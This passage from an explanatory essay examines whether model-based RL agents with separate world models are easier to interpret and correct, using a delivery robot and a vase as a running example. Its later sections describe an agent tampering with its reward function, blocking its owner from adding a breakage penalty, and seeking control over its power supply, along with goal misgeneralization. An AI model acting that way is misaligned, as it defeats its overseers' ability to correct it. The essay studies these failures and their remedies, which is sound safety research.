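Engineers who want to keep knowledge of the vase out of the policy would therefore have to remove the vase from the policy's goals and rewards as well as its camera images. The robot then couldn't steer around a vase in its way. The engineers could instead let the policy see only the labelled predictor's forecasts. But a policy that trains on real outcomes can learn that a forecast of 0.10 near the table should be 0.30, and this correction is itself a small predictor.

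A smaller policy has less room for a second model. Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing controller, for example, was hundreds of times smaller than the network that made its predictions. But simple, regular rules take little space. The Sokoban network applies the same 3-by-3 kernels at every square. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the strength of the plan-extending kernels by 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. A small policy can also use knowledge stored elsewhere, as the Doom controller did with the predictor's hidden state. And a policy too small to handle unfamiliar situations needs a planner for them, which again makes the robot slower. The Sokoban studies don't identify a size below which planning disappears, so engineers who shrink a policy would still have to probe it for plans.

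## Whether a separate predictor is easier to interpret

Researchers had to search the Sokoban agent's whole network to find its plans. With a separate predictor, designers know where the forecasts are, but most forecasts are still vectors of numbers that people can't read without tools to translate them. The translation is useful for oversight only if it covers what the agent acts on.

### Why a world model might be readable

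In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (early 2023), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that the world model should be the easiest part of an advanced AI to interpret, and that interpreting it would be enough for alignment even if the AI's plans and values stayed opaque. For instance, engineers could keep only the world model and train a new policy on top of it.

The argument is that a predictor learns about the same world people live in, whereas an agent's rules of thumb have no such shared reference point. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, some ways of summarising that world are efficient for almost any learner because they reflect how the world is organised. For example, a vase keeps its shape when someone carries it across a room, so a network that accurately predicts what happens in offices should develop something like the concept of a vase.

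Ruthenis also expects a world model to have a consistent format. The planner, the value function and other components all have to look up facts in it, which is easier if every fact follows the same conventions. Researchers who worked out those conventions could use them to read the whole model instead of deciphering it one feature at a time.

However, a format that works for the other components may be hard for people to interpret. Networks that train together can develop a private code, as in the example where forecasts of 0.30 and 0.31 stood for two different offices. Formats also vary between designs. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common interface for interpretability tools because current world models are built so differently.

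Ruthenis acknowledges evidence that today's language models lack a single, consistent world model. Researchers edited one model's stored facts to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as in Rome but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. A model that kept all its facts about the city together should have mentioned it. Ruthenis suspects that researchers have overlooked a unified world model in some systems and that other systems aren't yet capable enough to need one. Either explanation might be right, but both make the argument hard to test on current systems.

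One commenter on the essay also objected that there are many ways to divide up the world (people by profession or by ethnicity, for example) and that training determines which ones an AI learns. Ruthenis agreed that an AI learns only the abstractions it has a use for, but expected important concepts to be among them. Another commenter noted that the hypothesis, even if true, covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the AI has learned faithfully and that people can understand. Trees and dogs probably qualify, and a broken vase probably does too if the robot's training gives it some reason to notice one.

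### Decoding latent states into pictures

The most direct way to interpret a latent state is to decode it into a picture. This is hard to do with MuZero because it was originally trained only for value equivalence.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small MuZero agents on Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. The true state consists of two numbers, the car's position and velocity, while the agents' latent states consisted of four. When the researchers plotted the latent states in three dimensions, most of the grid of positions and velocities was still recognisable, but training had bent and stretched it. Situations with similar positions and velocities lay far apart if the car needed a long run-up to get from one to the other.

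De Vries and colleagues then traced a successful run through the latent space twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and letting the predictor continue from there. The two paths ran through different regions, when they should have coincided. A decoder trained only on encoded observations could therefore misread predicted states, which are the ones a supervisor wants to see. The agents still solved the task when they received a real observation only every tenth step, so the predictions were good enough to act on.

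Guei and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training the decoder jointly with MuZero, on predicted states as well. Their pictures therefore come from a modified agent and don't show how readable an unmodified MuZero is. When they decoded a Gomoku search tree, legal positions produced clear boards, and impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point, produced blurry ones. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The decoded board was blurry, but the predicted value still favoured Black, and such values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the end of a game.

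The quality of the decoded images was also largely unrelated to how well the agents played. In Breakout, Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the reconstruction loss from 1 to 35. The images were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and much better from 25 upward, but agents with a consistency loss scored between 359 and 384 throughout. Planning evidently didn't require most of what the better images showed.

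The reason is that the decoder and the value function can use different parts of the same vector. Suppose the delivery robot's latent state consists of n, the number of steps left, and b, which is 0 for an intact vase and 1 for a broken one:

picture = D(n, b)

value = 10 × 0.95ⁿ

With n = 4, changing b from 0 to 1 replaces the vase in the picture with shards and leaves the value at 8.15. A reviewer who sees the shards may assume that they affect the robot's plan, but the planner never uses b.

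A decoder can also draw things the latent state doesn't contain. If the latent state omits b and the vase breaks on 30% of trips, a decoder trained on squared pixel errors will draw a blend of 70% intact vase and 30% shards after every trip through the short corridor. A decoder trained with another loss can draw a sharp, typical vase instead, which is worse for the reviewer because it looks like a confident forecast. Engineers can check for both problems by editing the latent state and seeing whether the picture and the robot's choice change together.

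### Probes of the present and the future

Probes avoid some of these difficulties because each one tests for a single fact. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied probes to two separate predictors, IRIS and DIAMOND, that had learned to simulate Breakout and Pong. It reports the results as R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

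In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, and its vertical position with 0.58 and 0.57. Probes of the raw pixels scored below zero on both coordinates, so the networks had made the ball's position more accessible. Probes of the networks scored above 0.99 on the paddle's position, but a probe of the raw pixels did too, so that result is uninformative about the predictors.

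Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. This is weak evidence that the predictor uses those directions, since larger shifts in almost any direction might change the predictions more, and Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions.

A probe that reads the present correctly may reveal nothing about whether the forecast is right. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a predictor *faithful* if it meets two requirements. Two different true states never share a latent state, and predicting a step ahead gives the same result as taking the step and encoding what follows:

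f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}

To measure the latter, they let the predictor run for H steps without new observations and calculate

LRC(H) = R²(latent states encoded from the real run, latent states predicted for step H)

A faithful predictor scores 1 on latent rollout consistency (LRC) at every horizon. One demonstration used a simulated cart and pole, with a perfect encoding of the state and noise added only to the predicted transitions. The probes kept scoring 1 while the planner's reward fell.

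They then tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a JEPA-style predictor with a planner, on three simple control tasks. None of them solved the tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their rollouts went wrong within a few steps, especially when the agents were trained on images, which don't show velocities directly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward model, value function and policy and planned with the frozen predictor alone. The reward dropped sharply for the image-trained agents on two of the tasks. The removed components had been compensating for errors in the predictor's rollouts, so a supervisor who read those rollouts perfectly would have seen events that didn't happen and didn't determine what the agent did.

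Engineers can also train a predictor to be easier to probe. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) adds the probes' errors to a predictor's training loss. This made the chosen features, such as a game character's height and speed, easier to decode. Features left out of the loss were also easier to decode than they were from an untrained network, which matters for oversight because nobody can list every important feature in advance. The predictor's rollouts also drifted less.

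### A signal of accumulated confusion

Some probes estimate the predictor's reliability instead of facts about the world. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) trained a small DreamerV3 with about 12 million parameters on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching a target with an arm, and swinging up a pendulum. A probe then used the model's memory to estimate whether the model was currently surprised, meaning that the divergence between the predicted code and the encoder's code was above its median.

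The probe turned out to track a history of surprises. On the cart task, 80% of the variation in its output followed from the discounted count

C_t = Σ_i 0.95^i × [1 if the model was surprised i steps ago, otherwise 0]

compared with 52% for the current divergence alone. A robot surprised now and at each of the previous two steps would have a count of at least 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 2.85, while a robot surprised for the first time would have a count of 1.

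Aadithiyan examined whether this signal differs from the disagreement between several predictors. The main test compared moments with similar divergences but a ninefold difference in reconstruction error. On the cart task, the probability of ranking a high-error moment above a low-error one was 0.72 for the probe and 0.55 for the disagreement between five predictors. On a test of unfamiliar inputs, the disagreement scored 0.97 and the probe 0.49, which is no better than chance. The probe would therefore not warn the delivery robot when it first entered the storeroom, but might warn it after several wrong forecasts there.

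The main result did not hold on every task, and the probe was not always more useful than a simpler signal. Aadithiyan used the probe to decide when a model running on its own predictions should request a real observation, with requests allowed on 30% of steps. The table gives averages over several training runs and compares the probe with a rule that uses only the previous step's divergence.

| Task | Main test (0.5 is chance) | Highly surprising steps caught by the probe | Caught by the simpler rule |
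|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.72 | 63% | 63% |
| Reaching arm | 0.65 | 54% | 27% |
| Pendulum | 0.40 | 73% | 76% |

The pendulum task is the clear exception in the main test, because the probe did worse than chance on it. Moments with a large reconstruction error there tended to have slightly fewer recent surprises, so the wrong answer scored higher.

Aadithiyan describes the signal as causally used because removing its direction from the memory changed the probe's output far more than removing random directions did. A large change is unsurprising because the probe reads exactly that direction, but the change also lasted at least ten steps, which suggests that the memory carries the signal forward. However, removing the direction did not clearly change the accuracy of next-step predictions in any of five trained models. Two attempts to use the signal to correct value estimates from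 rollouts also failed. Giving less weight to confused rollouts made the estimates worse, and stopping those rollouts early made no reliable difference.

### Sorting the latent state by relevance

Engineers can try to organise the latent state in advance instead of searching a tangled one for useful directions. Jha and colleagues' CausalDreamer, which slightly improved planning on a Dreamer-style model, divides the latent state into four equal groups. The table illustrates the scheme with the delivery robot.

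| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can control it | The robot's position | Whether the vase is intact |
| The robot can't control it | A locked door | Sunlight on the wall |

Jha and colleagues keep the original image encoder frozen and train new networks to convert its output V into the four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the action as an input, and a reward predictor uses only the two reward-relevant groups. The loss is

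‖Q(all four groups) − V‖² + 0.1 × error in the predicted reward

where Q reconstructs the original latent state. The reconstruction term gives the vase a better chance of surviving than it had in MuZero's merged latent state.

To test the separation, Jha and colleagues rendered the same runs of two simulated tasks with different backgrounds. In CausalDreamer, 79% of the resulting change in one task and 74% in the other was in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding half of the original latent state. On variants of familiar tasks with new backgrounds, objects or mazes, the planner's average score rose from 0.246 to 0.307, but scores fell on all three variants with new mazes.

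A supervisor could use the reward-irrelevant groups as a list of what the agent is inclined to ignore, and treat a forecast change in the controllable reward-irrelevant group as a sign of a possible side effect. The current system can't be used this way yet, because its loss encourages reward information to enter the relevant groups but doesn't keep it out of the others, and the reward model that guides the planner uses all four. Jha and colleagues didn't test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions, and they report no significance tests. The grouping also depends on the reward used in training. If the owner adds a penalty for breaking the vase, the vase belongs in a different group, and engineers would have to retrain the groups.

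### World models written as programs

If a predictor is written as a program, a reviewer can read it without a decoder. For example, one line of the robot's world model might give an intact vase a 0.3 probability of breaking when the robot passes the table. The reviewer could search the program for "vase" to check that the model includes it, and correct the probability by hand if it is wrong.

WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis presented in 2024, works roughly this way. A language model writes a Python program that has to reproduce the agent's recorded experience, a planner uses the program to choose actions, and the language model revises the program when a prediction fails. Tang, Key and Ellis tested it on grid puzzles and text-based household tasks, where the agent receives a list of objects and their properties. A robot with a camera would need another network to produce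 that list, and that network would be as hard to read as any other. WorldCoder also favours programs that predict the agent can get a reward. This encourages exploration, but it means even a readable predictor can be biased towards the agent's goal.

Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (September 2025) is much more ambitious. It proposes building a standalone world model, without an agent, that contains enough knowledge to help solve alignment or comparably hard problems. Reading the model should be like learning a huge codebase and a new physics textbook together. Ruthenis wants to build it through compression, by searching for the shortest description of a large, varied dataset in a language such as Python. A neural network would be a long description because every weight adds to the length. The shortest one should instead define complex concepts in terms of simpler ones, in steps small enough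 for a person to follow. Ruthenis's evidence that such a description exists is that people can understand their own world models by breaking things into parts.

The agenda doesn't yet include a working method. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning a single abstraction well developed. Recognising the same object in different data is still at the conceptual stage, and work on dividing raw data into suitable training sets has barely begun. Commenters doubted the plan on several grounds:

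- There is no limit to what a model could learn about wrinkled shirts alone, so one commenter argued that only an agent with wants of its own can decide what is worth modelling. Ruthenis replied that people can make that choice when they select the data, and can combine the model's concepts themselves when they need a new one.
- A specialist in program induction, the field of learning programs from examples, thought that the plan required a near-complete solution to that field's central problem. Ruthenis answered that tools from other fields can make a hard problem easier. The specialist pointed out that the field already uses neural networks and hierarchical concepts, and remained unconvinced.
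- Another commenter cited a theorem by Shane Legg from 2006, according to which more powerful predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis replied that complexity doesn't rule out good organisation. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but anyone can look up an article.

The reply about Wikipedia is convincing, since Legg's theorem concerns the length of a program and not its layout, but the reply doesn't show that anyone can find a well-organised program with reasonable effort. It is also easier for developers to build larger networks that nobody can read, because computing power grows faster than the supply of researchers.

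### The missing comparison

In these studies, tools extracted some facts from some predictors. This doesn't show that separating the predictor made the facts easier to extract, because policies without a predictor can also contain readable information, such as the Sokoban agent's plans. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) mentions navigation agents that developed map-like representations without an explicit world model. It also notes that a network designed as a world model doesn't necessarily contain one by the paper's stricter definition.

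A fair test would compare two agents that differ only in whether they have a separate predictor, both trained on the same data and to the same level of performance. Researchers would give reviewers equal time and tools to study each agent, then measure how often the reviewers correctly forecast its actions and their consequences, including harms that the reward ignores. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

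The most relevant study is probably *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Chung and colleagues. It compared agents that plan with an explicit world model, agents that seem to plan inside an ordinary network, and agents that don't plan. Future actions were easier to predict from the explicit planners' plans than from the other agents' activations. This favours separation, but the agents also differed in architecture and training, so the separate predictor may not account for the whole difference.

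## Finding and changing an agent's goals

A separate predictor should make an agent easy to correct, because the owner can change the goal and leave the forecasts alone. Suppose the delivery robot's reward covers only arrival, and the owner adds a penalty of 8 for breaking the vase. The short route is then worth

8.15 − 0.3 × 0.95² × 8 = 5.98

and the long route is still worth 6.63. A planner that searches both routes to the end switches on its next trip, without any retraining. A trained policy keeps turning into the short corridor until engineers retrain it, because it doesn't take the reward as an input.

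The correction depends on the forecast as well as the penalty. If the predictor put the risk at 0.10, the short route would still be worth 7.42 and the robot would stay on it. Even with the right forecast, the penalty has to exceed 5.58 for the robot to change routes. An owner who set it to 5 would see no change in behaviour, but could tell from the planner's scores of 6.79 and 6.63 that the edit had worked and was slightly too small, whereas a policy network has no such scores to check.

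### Where the goal is stored

Most model-based agents store several versions of their goal. The table shows what each version contains just after the owner adds the penalty of 8.

| Component | What it contains | Effect on the robot | What updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | 10 for arrival, −8 for breakage | A full search picks the long corridor | The owner's edit |
| Value function | 8.57 for the first square of the short route, 6.98 for the long | A one-step search picks the short corridor | Learning from new trips or rollouts |
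| Policy prior | 0.99 for the short corridor | A search of 50 simulations never tries the long one | Training on the results of new searches |
| Trained policy | A probability near 1 for the short corridor | The robot takes the short corridor | Retraining |

An agent like MuZero combines the first three, so its behaviour after an edit depends on how much each contributes. The edit takes effect only as far as the search reaches. For example, a planner that looked two steps ahead would reach the vase and choose the long corridor even with the old value function.

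### Experiments with a changed reward

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) measured how well model-based agents adapt to a new reward, using an environment with two exits. An agent first learns that one exit gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2. The researchers then lower the better reward to 1 and start the agent beside that exit, in an area it can leave only by finishing the episode, so it sees the new reward only from there. After this, an agent that plans with a good model should head for the other exit from almost anywhere.

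A separate world model does little to help change an agent's goals if the agent plans poorly. The researchers scored agents by how many training steps they needed to adapt to a changed goal, weighted by how often they still failed. In a small grid world, an agent that recalculated every value from its learned model scored zero. An agent with the same kind of model that updated only the value of its current square scored 1,720. When the researchers added an irrelevant feature that multiplied the number of states by ten, the second agent's score rose to 15,670, about the same as the 14,920 scored by an agent with no model on the original grid.

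*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) identified another cause of failure. One agent's model predicted two steps ahead from a single action. The model was learned from past experience, so its predictions depended on how the agent had chosen the other action under the old reward. This breaks the neutrality condition even though the model never received a goal as input. After the reward changed, the agent mostly moved back and forth and reached neither exit.

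Wan and colleagues also tested DreamerV2 (an earlier version of Dreamer) and its predecessor PlaNet on a simulated arm with two targets. Both adapted poorly, as MuZero had in van Seijen and colleagues' work. PlaNet's result is more surprising because PlaNet chooses actions with the cross-entropy method and has no value function or policy that could go out of date. But its reward model is a network that learns from stored experience.

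An agent that keeps its old stored recordings continues to learn the old reward from them, but if it discards them all, it forgets the rest of the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that DreamerV2 with a small store of recordings learned the new reward at the changed target but forgot the reward at the other one. Deleting only the old recordings from the changed area brought both DreamerV2 and PlaNet close to the best possible performance. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) confirmed that the unmodified agents fail and proposed using different models for different parts of the environment.

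In all these experiments, the agent had to discover the new reward for itself. An owner who writes the reward function by hand avoids the dilemma, as long as the function can read the relevant facts from the predicted states.

### A new goal needs different predictions

A corrected goal also sends the planner to situations that the old goal avoided. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether predictors remain accurate there by taking models trained on one task and giving the planner another task in the same environment. For example, a model trained on recordings of an agent pushing a T-shaped block was used to plan how the agent could move around the block. Each position and action was familiar from training, but their combinations were rare.

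The model failed at this apparently easier task. In the training recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moved toward it, so a predictor could do well by learning what usually happened next and ignoring the action. Such a predictor approximates

p_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) × p(s′ | s, a)

which averages over the choices of the policy π that produced the recordings. For the drivers' recordings described earlier, that average is a 21% risk of breakage for both corridors. Assuming the forecast puts the breakage at step 2 either way, the new penalty would then take 1.52 off each route, and the robot would carry on using the short one.

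To check for this, Nam and colleagues held a situation fixed, substituted other actions and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the recorded behaviour was most uniform. They point out that low sensitivity doesn't prove a prediction wrong, since some actions do have similar effects.

They also gave some predictors the true state instead of images. Planning then worked at least as well as before on new tasks that involved only free movement. It got worse on every new task that required contact with objects, where prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. Image-based models deteriorated more. The planner carried out 25 steps before receiving a new observation, which gave errors more time to accumulate than in most robots. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that engineers can always change the goal and keep the predictor. Breaking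 a vase involves contact, and the robot's recordings may contain few examples of the manoeuvres that a more careful goal would require.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Some agents have no reward function that anyone can read. A trained policy is one example, and so is a human driver. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out the goal from behaviour. A world model and a goal together determine which policies are best, so a world model and an observed policy limit what the goal could be. (Richens and colleagues' procedure solves for a different unknown, recovering the world model from the policy's responses to known goals.)

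Suppose a driver values arrival at 10, discounts like the robot and knows that the risk is 0.3. If the driver always takes the long corridor and plans perfectly, the driver's penalty for breakage must be above 5.58. To get an exact figure, researchers often assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(short) = e^{β·V(short)} / (e^{β·V(short)} + e^{β·V(long)})

Here β measures how reliably the driver picks the better route. If the driver takes the long corridor on 66% of trips, β = 1 implies a penalty of 8.0 and β = 2 implies 6.8. A driver with β = −1, who tends to pick the worse route, would have a penalty of 3.1. All three combinations of β and penalty fit the 66% equally well.

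Observing the same driver in corridors of other lengths would reveal β, as long as the formula is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner, which here means any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. For every policy and every R, some planner produces that policy from that R. A robot that takes the short corridor could therefore fit any of these descriptions:

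- It wants a fast delivery and plans well.
- It has no goal, and its planner outputs the same behaviour whatever the reward.
- It gets a reward for each action it happens to take, and it looks only at the immediate reward.
- It wants a slow delivery, and its planner always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simpler theories doesn't rule out the last three, even though they look contrived. Any correct description has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. A description such as "no goal, and always do this" adds almost nothing to that minimum, while a realistic account of someone's aims and biases is probably longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so the exact opposite of the true goal is about as simple as the true one. These comparisons depend on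 the programming language used to measure length, and an artificial language could reverse them, but the argument applies to any reasonable one. To choose among the descriptions, people need assumptions about what counts as rational, which they can't get from behaviour alone.

A known world model does not fix this, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the environment and the policy perfectly. Knowing what the *agent* predicts does help with the narrower problem of telling a bad forecast from indifference. If the robot takes the short corridor with a penalty of 8 and a forecast of 0.10, the reviewer can see that it has underestimated the risk. Without the forecast, the robot might seem not to care about the vase.

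The greater advantage of a modular agent is that engineers wrote its planner. In V-JEPA 2-AC, they also supply the goal as a photograph, so they don't have to infer it. Even when the reward model is a network that nobody can read, engineers can give it two predicted states that differ only in the vase and compare the scores. This advantage shrinks as designers add learned proposals and value functions, because the effective planner then includes parts that nobody wrote.

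### Learning the wrong goal

Training creates a similar ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that stay capable in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. In its best-known experiment, an agent learned a platform game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The training rewards had been consistent with either goal, getting the coin or reaching the end.

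A learned reward model can make the same mistake. Suppose the right office had a green door in every training trip, and the reward model learned to give green doors high scores. On a new floor, the only green door belongs to a storeroom. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving a model-based agent's predictor can worsen the results when the reward model is wrong. Here, a better predictor might raise the share of trips that reach the planned door, and so leave the parcel in the storeroom, from 40% to 95%.

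Separation gives engineers a chance to find this error before the robot drives. They can test the reward model on a picture of the right office with a brown door and one of a storeroom with a green door, then correct its mistakes. But they first have to suspect that door colour is the problem, and they would need to retrain any value function trained on the old scores.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how often model-based agents learn wrong goals. The coin experiment used an agent without a world model. *AnyGoal* and the experiments with changed rewards tested model-based agents, but they measured whether an agent could adopt a new goal, not whether it had learned the intended one. A useful experiment would train agents with and without a separate reward model on the same misleading data, then measure how often each kind pursued the wrong feature and how much work engineers needed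 to find and fix the error.

### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun's design tries to prevent a goal from drifting by keeping part of it out of training altogether. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2024 lecture, LeCun describes an agent that searches for the actions with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost(s_T) + Σ_t guardrail cost(s_t)

The task cost scores the final predicted state, s_T. The guardrail costs are immutable and cover every step, so they could penalise a vase broken at step 2. In a version with several levels of planning, guardrails apply at every level. If the predictor can represent several possible outcomes, the planner can minimise either the average or the worst-case cost.

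Whether an agent plans for the average or the worst case is part of its goal. With a penalty of only 2, the short route has an average value of 7.60, so a planner that uses averages takes it. The short route's value when the vase breaks is 6.34, so a planner that plans for the worst case takes the long one. An owner who inspected only the penalty could not tell which route the planner would take.

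For a fully autonomous agent, LeCun proposes the fixed intrinsic cost and trainable critic described in the first section. Meta's examples of intrinsic costs include damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. A module called the configurator can adjust the costs for different tasks. LeCun wants engineers to use reinforcement learning to correct the world model or the critic, and only when a plan fails to produce the predicted result.

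This is the basis for LeCun's claim that such agents are controllable by design. The planner minimizes only the cost functions that engineers give it. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, also describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". In the conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he expects people to keep directing AI research assistants even if the assistants become better than people at solving individual problems.

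In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes objects that nobody knows which cost functions to write. LeCun's position paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and Byrnes argues that each could bring an agent into conflict with the people in charge of it. For example, an agent that has to keep its battery charged has a reason to gain control over its power supply if it predicts that people might refuse to charge it. Engineers could leave out these drives, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be necessary for learning, and many useful goals create the same incentive to gain resources and avoid interference.

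The position paper also suggests social drives, such as finding people's praise rewarding and their pain unpleasant. Byrnes sketches one way to build them. People would watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as "Is a human praising me right now?" Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze the network and add it to the intrinsic cost. But an agent could get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them drugs that made them happy and grateful.

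The network would also have to score situations unlike any in its training data, and the critic would have to estimate costs for plans unlike any it had observed. A planner makes this problem worse because it searches for low costs. If an unusual texture in a video caused the scoring network to assign too low a cost, the planner could find that texture and produce more of it. Keeping the network fixed would not remove the flaw.

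Defenders could reply that LeCun's paper is an early sketch and that people have selfish drives without being dangerous. Byrnes answers that people also have drives toward kindness, which nobody understands well enough to program, and that a plan for a new kind of intelligence should settle this question first. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* is more hopeful and suggests changes to the architecture in response.

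Byrnes's objection is strongest against an autonomous agent that can consider a very wide range of plans. The delivery robot, with two corridors and a hand-written penalty, has few ways to exploit an error. But even in small systems, a search can favor plans because the model misjudges them. CriticJEPA's predictions were far too optimistic for the plans that a search had selected, and a search can select for errors in a learned cost in the same way.

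In his position paper, LeCun says the intrinsic cost must not be open to learning or outside modification. This remedy prevents a good cost function from drifting, but it would also stop the owner from correcting a bad one. Engineers would have to decide who may change the function, as well as what it should contain.

### Pointing a goal at a learned concept

The penalty for breaking the vase works only if a program can tell when the vase is broken. If the predictor outputs a vector, engineers need a classifier to label it "intact" or "broken". They could train one on labelled photographs of whole vases and shards on the floor. But suppose the robot can pass the table on the far side, which takes one extra step and makes any shards fall behind the table, out of sight. If the classifier labels that state "intact", the plan has no penalty and a value of 10 × 0.95⁵ = 7.74. The planner chooses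 it over the long corridor, which has a value of 6.63, even though the vase still breaks on 30% of trips.

The classifier can also stop working when the predictor improves. If engineers retrain the encoder, the number that used to record the state of the vase may record something else. A fixed cost function then penalizes the wrong thing. Engineers have to freeze the encoder or recheck the classifier after each update.

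Broken vases are at least easy to photograph. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) considers the much harder case of an agent that should pursue whatever a particular person, the operator, values. The essay imagines a more powerful successor to EfficientZero, a variant of MuZero that learns from less data. Its world model would train only on the accuracy of its predictions, unlike MuZero's. An accurate model of the operator's surroundings should include the operator, so it might contain enough information to infer what the operator wants. The proposal has these steps:

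1. Search the world model for processes that behave like agents, and identify the operator among them.
2. Estimate the operator's policy, including what the operator would do in situations that have never arisen.
3. Infer a utility function U, which scores sequences of latent states, from that policy.
4. Give U to a hard-coded search that chooses the agent's actions.

The inference in step 3 favours goals that are simple and that the operator is good at achieving. In simplified form, the probability of a candidate goal is

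P(U) ∝ 2^{−L(U)} / q(U)

where L(U) is the number of bits needed to describe the goal, and q(U) is the chance that a randomly chosen policy would achieve it at least as well as the operator does. Suppose "deliver quickly" takes 10 bits and one random policy in 8 does as well as the operator. "Deliver without breaking anything" takes 12 bits, but only one in 64 does as well. Their scores are 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁶, so the careful goal is twice as likely in spite of its longer description.

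According to the essay, this method should treat people's mistakes as mistakes, because a goal that included them all would be complicated. But this formula gives only a slight advantage to goals that leave mistakes out. Adding a yes-or-no habit to the goal makes it about 1 bit longer and roughly halves the chance that a random policy does as well, so the two effects roughly cancel. Engineers would have to give simplicity more weight to keep the operator's bad habits out of the goal, but too much weight would also remove real values. The essay says the right balance probably isn't one to one and proposes finding it by experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that experiments on behaviour won't find it without a prior judgement about which actions are mistakes.

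Identifying the operator is no easier. Nobody knows how to list the processes that a neural network represents. A detector for competent agents with simple goals might pick out a chess program, a thermostat or evolution instead of the operator. The operator's values may also not translate naturally into the model's latent states. One commenter questioned the need for so much mathematics, arguing that researchers who could find agents inside a world model could simply see which one became active when the AI talked to the operator. That might locate the operator, but researchers would still have to separate the operator's goals from the operator's mistakes.

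The researchers became more doubtful as they worked on the essay. One came to see unwanted goals in the learned parts as the main problem. For example, networks that speed up the search could develop their own goals, and so could a world model powerful enough to simulate agents. Another concluded that the first very capable systems would probably learn their search process through end-to-end training, which would leave no hard-coded search to give the goal to. A third still thought a modular agent might be easier to align, but by less than expected.

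### Tampering with the reward

Some agents have a reason to change even a well-written goal. Suppose the delivery robot can reach a terminal that controls its reward function, set the reward for arrival to 100 and then make its delivery, all in 12 steps. A planner that predicts the rewards it will *receive* gives this plan a value of 100 × 0.95¹² = 54.0, far more than it gives either corridor.

Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues analysed this problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One of their remedies is to score every predicted future with the agent's current reward function. That function values the parcel's arrival at 10 whatever value the terminal holds, so the detour is worth 5.40 and the robot has no reason to make it.

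This remedy works only if the predictor forecasts the state of the world and a separate function scores that state. MuZero's dynamics function outputs rewards directly, and Dreamer's reward model learns from the rewards the agent has received. If either agent had ever come across the terminal, training would teach it to predict a reward of 100. V-JEPA 2-AC's cost function is outside the predictor and changes only when the operator changes it.

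Scoring by the present reward can create the opposite problem, an incentive to *protect* the reward function. Suppose the robot has no penalty for breakage yet, and the owner is walking to the terminal to add one. The robot could use one step to block the owner. If its predictor forecasts that the edit will make the robot take the long corridor, then leaving the owner alone is worth 6.63 by the present reward. Blocking the owner and taking the short corridor is worth 10 × 0.95⁵ = 7.74, so the robot blocks the owner.

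Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the planner ignores the possibility that its goal will change. It then assumes that it will carry out whatever sequence it chooses now. Going straight down the short corridor has a value of 8.15 and blocking the owner first has a value of 7.74, so the robot does not interfere. After the edit, its next search uses the new penalty and picks the long corridor.

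A planner that runs fixed action sequences through an action-conditioned predictor is already indifferent to corrections, because the predictor takes the future actions as given. Some components that designers add for speed could undo this. A value function trained on earlier corrections might give a low value to situations where the owner is near the terminal. Upper-level predictors, which forecast where a lower planner will end up, could learn the same pattern. To keep the robot indifferent, engineers would have to keep the effects of past corrections out of these components' training data.

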